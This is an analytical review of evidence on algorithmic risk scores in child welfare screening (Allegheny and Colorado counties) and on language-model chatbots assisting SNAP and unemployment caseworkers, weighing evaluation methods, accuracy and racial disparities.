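The evaluators estimated that this meant about 24 more children accurately investigated each month, but also about 11 more whose reports staff dismissed and who were soon reported again. The second increase could be due to chance.

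The evaluators found a larger initial effect with a different method, which extended the earlier monthly trend and measured how far the results departed from it when the tool arrived. The accuracy of investigations jumped by 10.2 points and then fell by 0.47 points a month, compared with 0.19 before the tool, although the difference between those two rates could also be chance. The share of children investigated had been falling by 0.45 points a month but levelled off. Staff may therefore have investigated more children than they would have without the tool, even though the average share investigated was lower than before.

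The definition of accuracy favors investigations. If an investigator finds nothing and a relative calls again a month later, the investigation counts as a success, even if the second call has no more substance than the first.

The county also wanted screeners to become more consistent, but the evaluation found no significant change. Only 11 screeners had handled at least 350 reports in both periods, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The evaluators write that the accuracy of investigations varied less between these screeners after the launch, but their table shows the standard deviation rising from 2.2 to 3.1 points.

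In the unadjusted figures, the share of children investigated rose from 48% to 53% among the same 11 long-serving screeners, but fell from 48% to 36% among all other screeners. The fairly steady average hid this difference.

The improvement was also almost entirely among white children. Accurate investigations rose from 43.0% to 49.5% for them but stayed at about 45.5% for Black children.

### The second Stanford evaluation

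In their 2023 evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared about 31,000 children from the same period before any tool was in use with about 20,000 children reported between 27 October 2019 and 2 October 2020. These totals count a child again for each new episode, so the later group contains about 16,000 different children. They followed each child for 180 days. They also made a second comparison, with reports of abuse, which the county must investigate and for which staff don't use the score.

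| Adjusted results, before → after | Reports staff could dismiss | Abuse reports |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 46.6% → 48.3% | Always |
| Accepted for services after investigation | 40.0% → 32.0% | 20.4% → 16.6% |
| Reported again within 180 days of an investigated report | 28.2% → 26.9% | 24.5% → 25.5% |
| Removed from home within 180 days of an investigated report | 8.0% → 5.3% | 4.4% → 2.9% |

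The rise of about 2 points in investigations came entirely from the highest-scoring families. The chance of an investigation rose from 56% to 77% for families under the High Risk Protocol. It fell by 4 to 7 points for the three lowest risk categories and barely changed for the second-highest. This is the clearest effect in either evaluation, and the default was meant to produce it.

Dismissals did not become less safe by the available measures. The share of dismissed children who had a new report within 180 days fell from 26.5% to 25.0%, and the share with a new report that led to services fell from 6.5% to 3.8%.

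The other results are hard to attribute to the tool. Acceptance for services fell by 8 points even though staff were investigating riskier families, but it also fell by 3.8 points after abuse reports. A rule change is one likely reason. Until March 2019, an investigation that reached its 60th day was automatically opened as a case. After that, it was automatically not opened. The evaluators removed the direct effect of this change by excluding investigations that had lasted that long, but investigators may still have handled shorter investigations differently once the deadline no longer opened a case for them.

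The estimate of the tool's effect on removals depends on the method of comparison. Removals fell by 2.7 points where staff had used the score and by 1.5 points after abuse reports. If other causes had lowered both by the same number of points, the tool would account for 1.2 points of the larger fall. But both falls amount to one-third of the earlier level, so if other causes had lowered both by the same proportion, the tool would account for none of it. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince decline to subtract one figure from the other, partly because the tool may have influenced later decisions in both kinds of case.

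Other policies had also changed. The county now investigated most new reports about families with an open case, which it had usually dismissed before September 2017. Staff originally had to visit any household with a child under seven before dismissing a report, but the county later lowered that age to four. The evaluators adjusted for open cases and for age, but they could not adjust for any unrecorded changes in the more than three years between the two periods.

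The results also depend heavily on the adjustments. Without them, acceptance for services rose slightly, from 36.8% to 38.7%, and new reports after an investigation rose from 23.4% to 30.0%. The later families had higher risk scores, but that explains only part of the reversal. If they had been reported again at the earlier rates for their risk categories, about 25% would have had new reports, not 30.0%. The rest of the reversal must come from other parts of the evaluators' model, which also accounted for open cases, earlier reports and the pandemic.

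COVID-19 is the hardest problem to correct for. About 60% of the later period fell after 15 March 2020. Even children reported on the period's first day had a 180-day follow-up that ran into late April, so the pandemic overlapped with every follow-up in that period. The evaluators adjusted for reports made after 15 March, but not for earlier reports whose follow-up ran past that date. With schools closed, fewer adults outside the family saw children, so new reports could have dropped because fewer people were looking.

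### When the score was wrong

Until February 2019, the software miscalculated some of the tool's inputs on live reports, often entering a zero where the county's records held a higher number, so the displayed scores were often too low. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could see the correct facts in the county's databases. Researchers later compared the scores screeners saw with the scores the model should have produced.

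De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) were the first to study how Allegheny's call screeners used the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues recount that the study found screeners' decisions moved closer to the score after its launch, but that screeners followed the score less when it was wrong.

Cheng and Chouldechova examined 14,475 reports from the faulty period. Among reports with the same displayed score and similar allegations, staff were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct, and nearly 4 percentage points less likely when it was too high. Each extra point on the displayed score went with a rise of 1.1 percentage points in the chance of an investigation, so understating the score made about as much difference as displaying a score 11 points higher.

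Screeners may not have noticed that the score was wrong. Someone who had read the file would have known about the history that the software had turned into a zero, and could have acted on it whatever the score. The study is good evidence that staff used their own information, but weaker evidence that they can recognise a bad score. They also corrected much less for scores that were too high, the kind of error that sends an investigator to a family that may not need one.

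The fault was present throughout the post-launch period covered by the first Stanford evaluation. The gain of 2.9 points therefore came from a tool that showed staff some wrong scores, and nobody knows how much larger it would have been with correct ones. After the repair, decisions followed the displayed score far more closely. Among reports about Black or white children with similar allegations, each extra point of the score was associated with a rise of 1.9 percentage points in the chance of an investigation, compared with 0.6 before the repair. The county had introduced a new model and new defaults only weeks before the repair, so the repair may not explain all of the change.

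Cheng and Chouldechova also compared screeners by experience. Of the 76 who worked between December 2016 and December 2019, 11 were senior staff from before the tool, 16 were regular staff who arrived later, and 49 were temporary. At a displayed score of 13, close to the average, newer regular staff were about 6 percentage points less likely to investigate than senior staff facing a similar report. Their decisions also followed the score slightly more closely. Each additional point on the score raised their likelihood of investigating by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for senior staff. All three groups compensated about equally well when the score was too low.

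These results fit the split in the first evaluation, but they don't establish which group was right, since nobody knows which children were in danger. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced people, which might explain part of the difference. If the difference is real, the tool's influence will grow as senior staff leave, even if the software doesn't change.

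### Did the tool narrow the racial gap?

About 13% of Allegheny's residents are Black, but about half of the reports involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the tool, conclude that it narrowed this gap. Critics had feared that a score built on county records would widen it.

The analysis covers 79,725 reports that staff could dismiss, made between January 2010 and September 2019, and excludes families with open cases. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child than if it involved white children but no Black ones. After the launch, this gap narrowed by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, it narrowed from 6.4 points to 3.3. The gap narrowed most, by 6 points, among reports scoring 18 to 20, where staff investigate by default and have less room for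 individual judgement. The overall gap fell sharply in the year of the launch and then partly returned, but the reduction lasted among the highest-scoring reports.

The gap in removals within three months narrowed by about half, from 3.7 points. When the researchers used abuse reports as a comparison group, they estimated a reduction of 1.7 points, with a 95% range from a 3.5-point reduction to a 0.1-point increase.

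Staff could have narrowed the gap by making more mistakes, which could harm children, so Rittenhouse and colleagues counted the reports that staff dismissed but where a child entered foster care within six months. As a share of all reports, these missed cases fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18% for both groups. They rose among abuse reports, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the drop.

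The fall in missed cases is less convincing evidence that the score helped. Missed cases fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children, but the researchers had no comparison group for this measure because staff never dismiss abuse reports. Their figures for abuse reports imply that removals within six months fell by about 25% for white children and 20% for Black children. Courts were therefore removing fewer children anyway, which alone could have reduced missed cases.

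The second Stanford evaluation found more mixed results for screening. The adjusted gap in investigations narrowed from 5.0 points to 3.4, which could be chance, while the unadjusted gap doubled from 6.7 points to 13.5. These results may be compatible with those of Rittenhouse and colleagues, whose data end in September 2019, just before the evaluation's later period begins. The gap had already started to widen again by then, and the evaluation includes families with open cases.

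The size of the remaining gap also depends on what researchers hold constant. In reports made after the repair, Cheng and Chouldechova found that staff were 5.5 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than white children with the same score. After adjusting for the allegations and other features of the report, the difference was 0.7 percentage points and could be due to chance. This is evidence against screeners treating race itself as a sign of danger, but it can't rule out bias in who gets reported or in the records behind the score.

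In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues estimated that if the score alone had decided, the gap in investigations between Black and white children would have been 20 points, compared with 9 under the decisions staff actually made. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That is true, but the estimate is still useful to any agency thinking of reducing its staff's discretion. The two studies' findings are also compatible, because Cheng's team compared staff who had the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse's team compared them with staff who had no tool.

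In *The Devil Is in the Details* (2023), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group argued that some technical choices in the tool's design were really policy choices, such as showing staff only the highest score in the household and using records that a family can never shed, like past contact with the criminal justice system. The first objection has some support in the data of Rittenhouse and colleagues, who note that reports about Black children tend to involve more children. Each additional child gives a household another chance of producing a score of 18.

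The county publicly defends the tool as supporting professional judgement, not replacing it. It also cites an ethical review by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who found the tool appropriate largely because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. But accuracy does not answer the objection about household scores, which is that the county turns predictions into a default whether or not they are accurate. The racial gap narrowed most where that default applied. The critics have a good case that the county should justify the rule openly, but the evidence so far doesn't show that the rule widened the racial gap between families with similar scores.

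### How the results compare with the offline tests

The developers' offline tests had measured whether children with higher scores were more likely to enter foster care. Unadjusted figures from the 2023 evaluation show that these children were still more likely to enter foster care when the score was in live use.

| Removed within 180 days | Investigated, before the tool | Investigated, 2019–20 | Dismissed, before the tool | Dismissed, 2019–20 |
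|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Risk Protocol | 4.1% | 2.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Low | 3.6% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Medium | 4.8% | 3.5% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| High | 8.9% | 6.4% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| High Risk Protocol | 12.4% | 9.3% | 7.1% | 2.8% |

Combined with the number of children in each category, these figures give a rough AUC for investigated children of 0.63 before the tool and 0.61 in 2019–20. Both are far below the 0.76 that the developers had reported for the second version, but live use can't have caused that gap, because the AUC was already 0.63 before the tool existed. The measures differ because the table uses the household's highest score instead of each child's own, sorts children into only five categories and follows them for 180 days instead of two years. Live use could explain only the drop from 0.63 to 0.61, so the score ranked children almost as well in use as before.

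Nobody could have predicted from the AUC how often supervisors would override the defaults, or how newer screeners would differ from senior ones. The AUC also applied to a model with correct inputs, but for more than two years staff used a model with some incorrect inputs.

The old records would have misled anyone who used them to forecast removals. Before the tool, staff investigated 51% of the children in the top category, and 9.7% of all children in that category were removed from home within 180 days. With the tool, staff investigated 82%. If the old removal rates for investigated and dismissed children had continued, 11.4% of the category would have been removed, but the actual share was 8.2%. Removals of top-category children after abuse reports fell by about a tenth over the same period, but adjusting for that decline lowers the forecast only to about 10.2%. Selective labels could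 account for much of the remaining difference if staff had mostly been investigating the high-scoring children who were in most danger.

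## Can a tool do more good in use than its accuracy suggests?

In one Colorado county, giving child welfare teams a risk score appears to have reduced harm to children, even though the teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. In a randomised trial, Grimon and Mills found that injury-related hospital admissions fell by 21% while the overall investigation rate stayed the same. Because the trial was randomised, policy changes and the pandemic, which complicated the results from Allegheny, are unlikely explanations. The tool's accuracy on stored cases was ordinary and did not indicate how it would help. However, the estimates are imprecise, and studies of similar tools elsewhere have found different patterns.

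### How the trial worked

The county sends most reports about children to teams of about five workers, who meet on weekday mornings. A team reads out the report, looks up the family's history and discusses the case until everyone agrees whether to investigate. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included about 170 workers, who investigated about 30% of the children.

The tool came from the Centre for Social Data Analytics, a New Zealand research group whose leader, Rhema Vaithianathan, also helped develop Allegheny's tool. Like Allegheny's, the Colorado tool scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a risk below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with child welfare agencies, and workers could look up nearly all of that history themselves.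 Workers knew that the model did not use the current allegation.

When a household first appeared in the trial, software decided at random whether teams could see the household's scores, and the household kept that status if someone reported it again. Teams were free to ignore the score, but they recorded it in their notes for 73% of the children whose scores were available. Use may have been higher, since a team could check the score and forget to record it. The main results compare all children whose scores were available with all children whose scores were not, so they measure the effect of offering the score.

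Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children through statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of visit that earlier research had linked to maltreatment, starting 30 days after the report to exclude treatment that an investigation prompted.

### Fewer injuries from the same number of investigations

The ranges below follow from the published standard errors. One visit can count in several rows.

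| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without the score | Change with the score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 54.3 | −6.9 | −15.3 to +1.5 |
| Injuries | 16.6 | −3.4 | −7.1 to +0.3 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 13.7 | −1.6 | −4.9 to +1.7 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 7.9 | −3.4 | −6.9 to +0.1 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.2 to +0.2 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 to +0.5 |

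All six estimates point towards less harm, but any one of them could be due to chance, so Grimon and Mills put them on a common scale and averaged them into a "harm index". The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a unit based on how much children differ from one another, when the score was available. Children who entered foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not, so the fall was about a ninth of that gap.

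The decline was steepest among the worst-affected 1% of children. The published rates imply that this group included about 31 of the 2,098 children without the score and 16 of the 2,583 with it. Total hospital visits barely changed, which suggests that families had not stopped seeking care.

### Teams did not copy the score

Without the score, teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, and this hardly changed when they could see it, so more frequent investigation of high-scoring children does not explain the tool's benefit. The current allegation often determines whether a team investigates, because state law requires an investigation of some allegations and rules it out for others, whatever the family's history. Many high-scoring families had also had recent contact with the agency, which in the previous year had investigated 30% of the children with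 a score of 20.

Teams that saw the score made different choices among children with similar scores. Because assignment was random, the children in both groups should have faced the same danger on average before anyone intervened. Yet the children whom teams dismissed came to less harm afterwards, by 0.06 standard deviations, if the team had seen the score. The agency had not investigated these children, so the difference suggests that teams with the score were better at recognising who was safe. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when teams did not.

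Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising the family's history, which left teams more time and attention for what the score omitted, such as the new allegation and recent changes at home. The teams' notes offer some support for this. Mentions of siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63% of cases, and words about timing or history, such as "prior" and "new", rose from 65% to 69%. The benefit was also concentrated in difficult cases. The harm index fell by about 0.10 standard deviations in cases where the notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear", but did not change in other cases.

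The notes are weak evidence about how people reasoned. Writing down a score for each child could by itself lead a note-taker to mention siblings. The topics in the notes predicted whether a team had seen the score with an AUC of only about 0.55. The hospital and injury results are better evidence that decisions improved than the notes are evidence of why they improved.

### Predicting risk and predicting the benefit of acting

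Grimon and Mills also suggest that workers considered both how much danger a child was in and how much an investigation would help. The tool predicted only risk. In a hypothetical example, a team can investigate only one of two families.

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| History | Many reports, investigated four months ago | None |
| Score | 19 | 6 |
| Risk of serious injury without an investigation | 40% | 15% |
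| Risk with an investigation | 38% | 5% |
| **Benefit of investigating** | **2 points** | **10 points** |

Family A's child is in more danger, but social workers already visit the home and another investigation would add little. Family B has a new problem that nobody has dealt with. If a county had 100 families of each type and could investigate only 100 in total, choosing the families at highest risk would prevent two serious injuries, while choosing those an investigation would help most would prevent ten.

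A standard benchmark would give the worse policy a higher score. Suppose a tester checks both rankings against what happens when nobody investigates. Ranking type A above type B gives an AUC of 0.66, and the opposite ranking gives 0.34, which is worse than guessing. Coston and colleagues' counterfactual model, which predicts risk without an investigation, would still put Family A first. To choose families by benefit, a tool must also predict what would happen with an investigation.

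The trial does not establish that workers reasoned this way. Its tests of who was investigated mostly measure danger, such as injuries and later hospital visits, rather than how much each child gained from a worker's visit. Workers may have become better at judging risks that the score left out. Both explanations fit the flat relationship between scores and investigations, and both could be true.

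### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

State law would not have allowed the county to let the algorithm decide which children to investigate, so Grimon and Mills simulated that policy. They took the children whose scores teams had not seen, supposed that the county had investigated the top 30% by score, and estimated what would have happened to each child.

| Team's actual decision | Algorithm's decision | Harm assumed under the algorithm |
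|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | As recorded |
| Dismiss | Dismiss | As recorded |
| Investigate | Dismiss | As recorded, as if losing the investigation did no damage |
| Dismiss | Investigate | Recorded harm minus an assumed benefit, but never below the level for no visits |

The third assumption is generous to the algorithm, because some of those investigations presumably protected children. The size of the benefit in the last row is unknown, so the researchers tried a range of values. When they assumed that an investigation reduced harm by less than one standard deviation, teams with the score did better than the algorithm alone, though the difference could be due to chance. On child harm, the simulation supports the conclusion that the teams did about as well as a favourable version of automation, which is more cautious than the claim in the paper's abstract that people and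 algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation".

The simulation also gives every newly investigated child the same potential benefit. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that workers succeeded partly by recognising which children would benefit more. If high-scoring children tend to gain less from another investigation, the algorithm would do worse than a simulation based on the average benefit suggests.

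The researchers needed fewer assumptions to estimate which children the algorithm would select for investigation, since this depends only on the scores. It would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams did without the score. The simulation showed no sign that these extra investigations would reduce harm in those groups more than teams with the score did.

A milder policy would require an investigation whenever a score is very high, much as Allegheny does by default. Among children with a score of 20, those dismissed by teams that did not have the score later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with 0.1 for those dismissed by teams that did. Teams with the score had apparently already found most of the endangered children in this group, so a mandatory rule would have added little.

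### How reliable is the result?

The trial was large for its field but too small to measure the effect precisely. The 95% range for the fall in the harm index runs from almost zero to 0.10 standard deviations, and the range for injuries runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. An estimate that only just passes a significance test is also more likely to be too large than too small.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Investigations were the agency's main way of helping, and their number did not change. To lower average harm by 0.05 standard deviations when only 30% of children were investigated, each investigation would have had to prevent, on average, about 0.17 standard deviations more harm than before (0.05 ÷ 0.30). Teams would have investigated many of the same children without the score, so the gain from each redirected investigation must have been larger still. That is possible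 if these investigations reached children in serious danger, but the true effect may well be smaller than the estimate.

Grimon and Mills planned much of the analysis in advance, and they registered the trial in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), a public list of economics experiments, before it began. They registered the six hospital outcomes but not the method of combining them. Other methods give similar results, though the evidence is weaker for a simple count of visits. They also did not register the comparison of the worst-affected 1%, and their claim that the tool paid for itself depends on it. They assume that the tool spared about 20 children from maltreatment, saving at least $62,500 per child, against costs of about $280,000 over two years.

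Errors in the software also disturbed the random assignment. The researchers excluded 238 children whose original status had been overwritten. They corrected statistically for another error, which made large sibling groups without a listed mother more likely to receive the score. A third error moved 80 children from the group without scores to the group with scores. Even if none of those 80 had come to harm without the score, the estimated fall in the index would be 0.04 standard deviations, but it would no longer be statistically significant.

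The evidence on inequality is much weaker than the evidence on harm. The estimated gaps in the harm index narrowed by 55% to 82% for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children, but none of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant combined result, but the authors withdrew it after tracing it to a software command that mishandled their data.

Only 170 of the children, or 4%, were Black. In the main regression, teams without the score were 43 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With the score, the gap almost disappeared. But some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, and the change was not statistically significant in the version of the analysis the researchers had registered. The result doesn't establish whether such tools reduce racial disparities, but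 it justifies a larger trial in a county with more Black families.

The tool's developers were closely involved in the trial. Vaithianathan's group supplied the scores and ran the random assignment, and she helps to lead the wider research programme that includes the trial. But Grimon and Mills did not build the tool, Princeton University's Center for Health and Wellbeing funded the project, and the main outcomes came from hospital records, which a developer would have had little opportunity to influence.

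### Similar tools in other counties

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran a parallel trial in Douglas County, Colorado, with another tool from the same developers. The county introduced the tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The Centre's *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) describes how the developers checked the tool's scores against records of severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents before the trial.

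The Douglas County trial found slightly shorter discussions and slightly more investigations of high-risk children, but it was too small to show whether children were safer. The pandemic also disrupted it, and its design made the groups harder to compare. The county assigned the score to teams, not households, so a family could fall into a different group each time someone reported it. If half the teams had the score, a family reported three times would have only a one-in-eight chance of never having its score shown. The trial's lack of a clear benefit is therefore not evidence against Grimon and Mills's result.

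Transcripts from Douglas County suggest a reason why the effects might differ. Eiermann and colleagues studied discussions of 207 reports and found only two in which a high score changed the decision. When a score contradicted the team's view, workers usually explained it away, for example by saying that old problems had inflated it. Scores and decisions had no clear relationship, as in Grimon and Mills's county. But Douglas County told its teams to open the score after their initial discussion, while teams in the other county saw it before they deliberated. Seeing the score first can change what a team discusses, rather than only confirming or challenging a view the team already holds. Nobody has tested this explanation by randomly varying when teams see the score.

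In Northampton County, by contrast, the score affected decisions in the expected way. Baron and colleagues found that it led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. Supervisors there were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, so the score may have been more directly relevant to their decision.

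### Could a benchmark have predicted the result?

The tool in Grimon and Mills's trial had an AUC of 0.76 on stored cases. A very similar tool in another western US county had the same AUC but different effects. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, compared morning teams, which could see the score, with afternoon teams, which could not. Access to the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk reports but did not increase investigations of high-risk ones, and the effects faded over time.

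That comparison is less reliable than a randomised trial. The researchers could not tell morning meetings from afternoon ones in the pre-launch data. One of the researchers also leads the group that developed the tool. They did not examine hospital visits, so they might have missed a benefit like the one Grimon and Mills found. Even so, an agency that knew only the AUC of 0.76 could not have predicted how either county's staff would respond.

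Haim and Vaithianathan also report that the score predicted removals better than staff decisions did, and conclude that following it would have produced better results on average. But staff were not trying to predict removals. A worker who dismisses Family A and investigates Family B would score poorly in this comparison, even though that is the more useful choice.

A benchmark could measure the benefit of acting only if the agency already had good evidence of how past investigations changed children's outcomes. Even then, it would leave out the workers. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the benefit depended on what workers noticed in a report after seeing a score that didn't take the report into account.

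## Does a more accurate language model make caseworkers more accurate?

In a 2025 experiment on food assistance, caseworkers answered more questions correctly when a chatbot's suggestions were more accurate, but they scored well below the best chatbots. In a trial in Colorado's unemployment insurance system, staff with a language model did no better than staff without one, although reviewers tended to prefer the model's drafts to the agency's past work. As with risk scores, the benefit depended on both the quality of the output and what staff did with it.

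### How the food assistance experiment worked

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, helps low-income US households buy food. Caseworkers at nonprofits advise people on whether to apply and what to report. They may also cover a dozen or more other programmes, so few are experts in SNAP's rules. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbot suggestions would help caseworkers give accurate answers.

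The researchers first built a benchmark of 770 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, write questions based on federal data about common errors in SNAP cases. Professional SNAP auditors then chose realistic questions from more than 3,400 candidates, and at least two auditors checked each answer, according to the dataset's public page, cornellbgl's *SNAP_scenarios*. The researchers share 500 of the questions on request and withhold the other 270 in case language models learn the released ones during training.

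In one question, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The deduction is valid if the client is a senior receiving Social Security payments, but not if the client is younger and has no legal disability.

Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, with about four years' experience on average, each answered 45 questions. A control group of 31 saw no suggestions, and the other 94 saw one with each question. The researchers had fixed in advance how many of the 45 suggestions would be wrong, from none to 21. The suggestions came from two versions of GPT-4o, given instructions written for a real caseworker chatbot made by Nava, a public benefit corporation. For each question, SNAP experts helped choose the most helpful correct suggestion and the most plausible wrong one, if the models had produced any.

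### Better suggestions helped, but not fully

| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49% |
| Low accuracy | 26 | 53–73% | 57% |
| Medium accuracy | 17 | 80–93% | 73% |
| High accuracy | 51 | 96–100% | 76% |

Caseworkers scored 49% unaided, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers built the questions from mistakes that specialised agency staff make, and caseworkers said only about half the questions resembled situations they met with clients, so the score doesn't measure how accurate their everyday advice is.

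All three groups with suggestions did better than the control group. Caseworkers in the high-accuracy group averaged 76%, but would have scored at least 96% if they had accepted every suggestion. On hard questions, caseworkers averaged only 65% even when every suggestion was correct. According to Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers' accuracy rises with the chatbot's until the chatbot is right about 80% of the time, and then starts to level off. They call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

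The evidence that caseworkers fell short of accurate chatbots is strong, but the evidence for a levelling-off is weaker. Caseworkers' accuracy rose by three points between the medium and high groups, and the published standard errors imply a 95% range from a four-point fall to a ten-point rise. A constant habit could produce nearly the same results without any plateau. Suppose caseworkers accept 60% of suggestions, whatever their quality, and answer the remaining questions with their unaided accuracy of 49%. Then

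caseworkers' accuracy = 0.6 × chatbot's accuracy + 0.4 × 49%.

For chatbots that are right 63%, 87% and 98% of the time, roughly the middle of each group, the formula gives 57%, 72% and 78%. The actual results were 57%, 73% and 76%.

If the habit is constant, each extra point of chatbot accuracy adds 0.6 points to caseworkers' accuracy, however good the chatbot already is. But if the plateau is real, improving a chatbot that is already right 90% of the time would add very little. The medium group had only 17 people, so a larger one would help show which explanation is right.

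### Accepting wrong suggestions and rejecting right ones

The caseworkers accepted some wrong suggestions (over-reliance) and rejected some correct ones (under-reliance), apparently because they could not tell them apart. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, which means almost no relationship. They reported following about 70% of suggestions on average, and their agreement with good and bad chatbots did not differ significantly. Allegheny's call screeners had partly made up for faulty scores, but they had the family's records, whereas the SNAP caseworkers had only their own knowledge because the researchers had asked them not to look anything up.

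Caseworkers who rated their chatbot as more accurate scored higher. Even the worst chatbot was right about as often as an unaided caseworker, so people who trusted their chatbot more usually gained from it, whichever one they had. Their higher scores therefore aren't evidence that they were better at judging its accuracy.

The researchers also compared answers to the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. They classed these questions as easy, medium or hard by how well the control group did on them. The last column below, calculated from the other three, shows how often a chatbot must be right before its correct suggestions outweigh its wrong ones.

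| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| **All (35)** | **38%** | **73%** | **19%** | **36%** |

On easy questions, a correct chatbot suggestion raised caseworkers' accuracy by about 10 points, and a wrong one lowered it by about 45. A chatbot would therefore need to be right more than four times for every time it was wrong to avoid lowering accuracy overall. On hard questions, caseworkers' accuracy was already so low that wrong suggestions could reduce it only slightly, so even a poor chatbot would help. The results for easy questions come from only four questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern also holds between medium and hard questions.

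Overall accuracy can therefore hide harm. Two chatbots might both be right 85% of the time, even though one gets 95% of easy questions right and the other 75%. The second would make caseworkers worse at questions they could mostly have answered alone.

Under-reliance nevertheless led to more wrong answers than over-reliance did. Based on the averages for all 35 questions, caseworkers using a chatbot that is right 85 times in 100 would still answer about 23 of those 85 questions wrongly. The 15 wrong suggestions would cause them to miss only about three questions that they would otherwise have got right. Gosciak and colleagues also conclude that unused correct suggestions are the larger problem.

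That conclusion is based on counting every mistake equally. A family wrongly told it is ineligible may never apply, whereas a mistake about a deduction may only change the size of its benefit. The researchers suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as eligibility.

If a developer tells caseworkers that a chatbot is highly accurate, they may accept more of its suggestions, both correct and wrong. A warning about its limits could lead them to reject more of both. Quoting the relevant policy beside each answer is more promising, because caseworkers can then check it. However, checking takes time and attention, and 37% of the participants failed a question designed to test whether they were reading carefully. The researchers are now studying whether citations improve accuracy.

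### Why the researchers set the chatbot's accuracy themselves

A trial of one model can be out of date by the time it is published. Gosciak and colleagues instead set the chatbot's accuracy themselves and estimated how caseworkers' accuracy changes with it. An agency can test a new chatbot on the same kind of questions and use that estimate to roughly forecast how much the chatbot would help.

Nava's own chatbot answered 85% of the experiment's multiple-choice questions correctly, which would put it in the medium group. It got 76% right when the researchers asked the same 89 questions without answer options. They think this was partly because open questions are more ambiguous and invite irrelevant detail. Clients don't supply a list of possible answers, so 76% is the better guide to live use. That score falls between the low and medium groups, in a range the experiment did not cover. The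 constant-habit formula would predict that caseworkers using the chatbot would be about 65% accurate, not 73%.

The forecast depends on people responding to a new model's mistakes as they did to GPT-4o's. The researchers spread the wrong suggestions across questions that experts had labelled easy, medium and hard. A better model might fail almost only on hard questions, where wrong suggestions did the least damage, but its wrong answers might also be more convincing. A single test of 45 questions also can't show how trust develops over months of use.

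The benchmark itself will need updating as well. A federal law passed in 2025 ended SNAP eligibility for many groups of immigrants, including refugees.

Caseworkers in the experiment also did not have to write a question for a chatbot or sort through a poor reply. They typically took 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, but real conversations with a chatbot could take longer.

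### What happened in the live pilot

Nava also tried its chatbot in live casework, in a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes the results. The chatbot was part of Benefit Navigator, a website that caseworkers use to find benefits and tax credits for clients. It drew its answers from sources Nava had vetted, and linked to those sources.

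The evaluators used product logs, surveys and interviews to measure how much caseworkers used and liked the chatbot, and whether it made their work less demanding. They did not report whether clients received more accurate advice. Their estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40% comes from the experiment's set questions. The figure also appears to be relative, since 40% of the unaided score of 49% is about 20 percentage points.

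About 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot, and they sent it 14 prompts each on average, or one a week. Use fell over time. Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives several reasons. Some caseworkers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot about the chatbot. Others felt they already knew the answer, or were used to looking it up on official websites. The chatbot could not list nearby shelters or hotlines. Some caseworkers also worried that its rules were out of date and wanted each answer to show when it was last updated.

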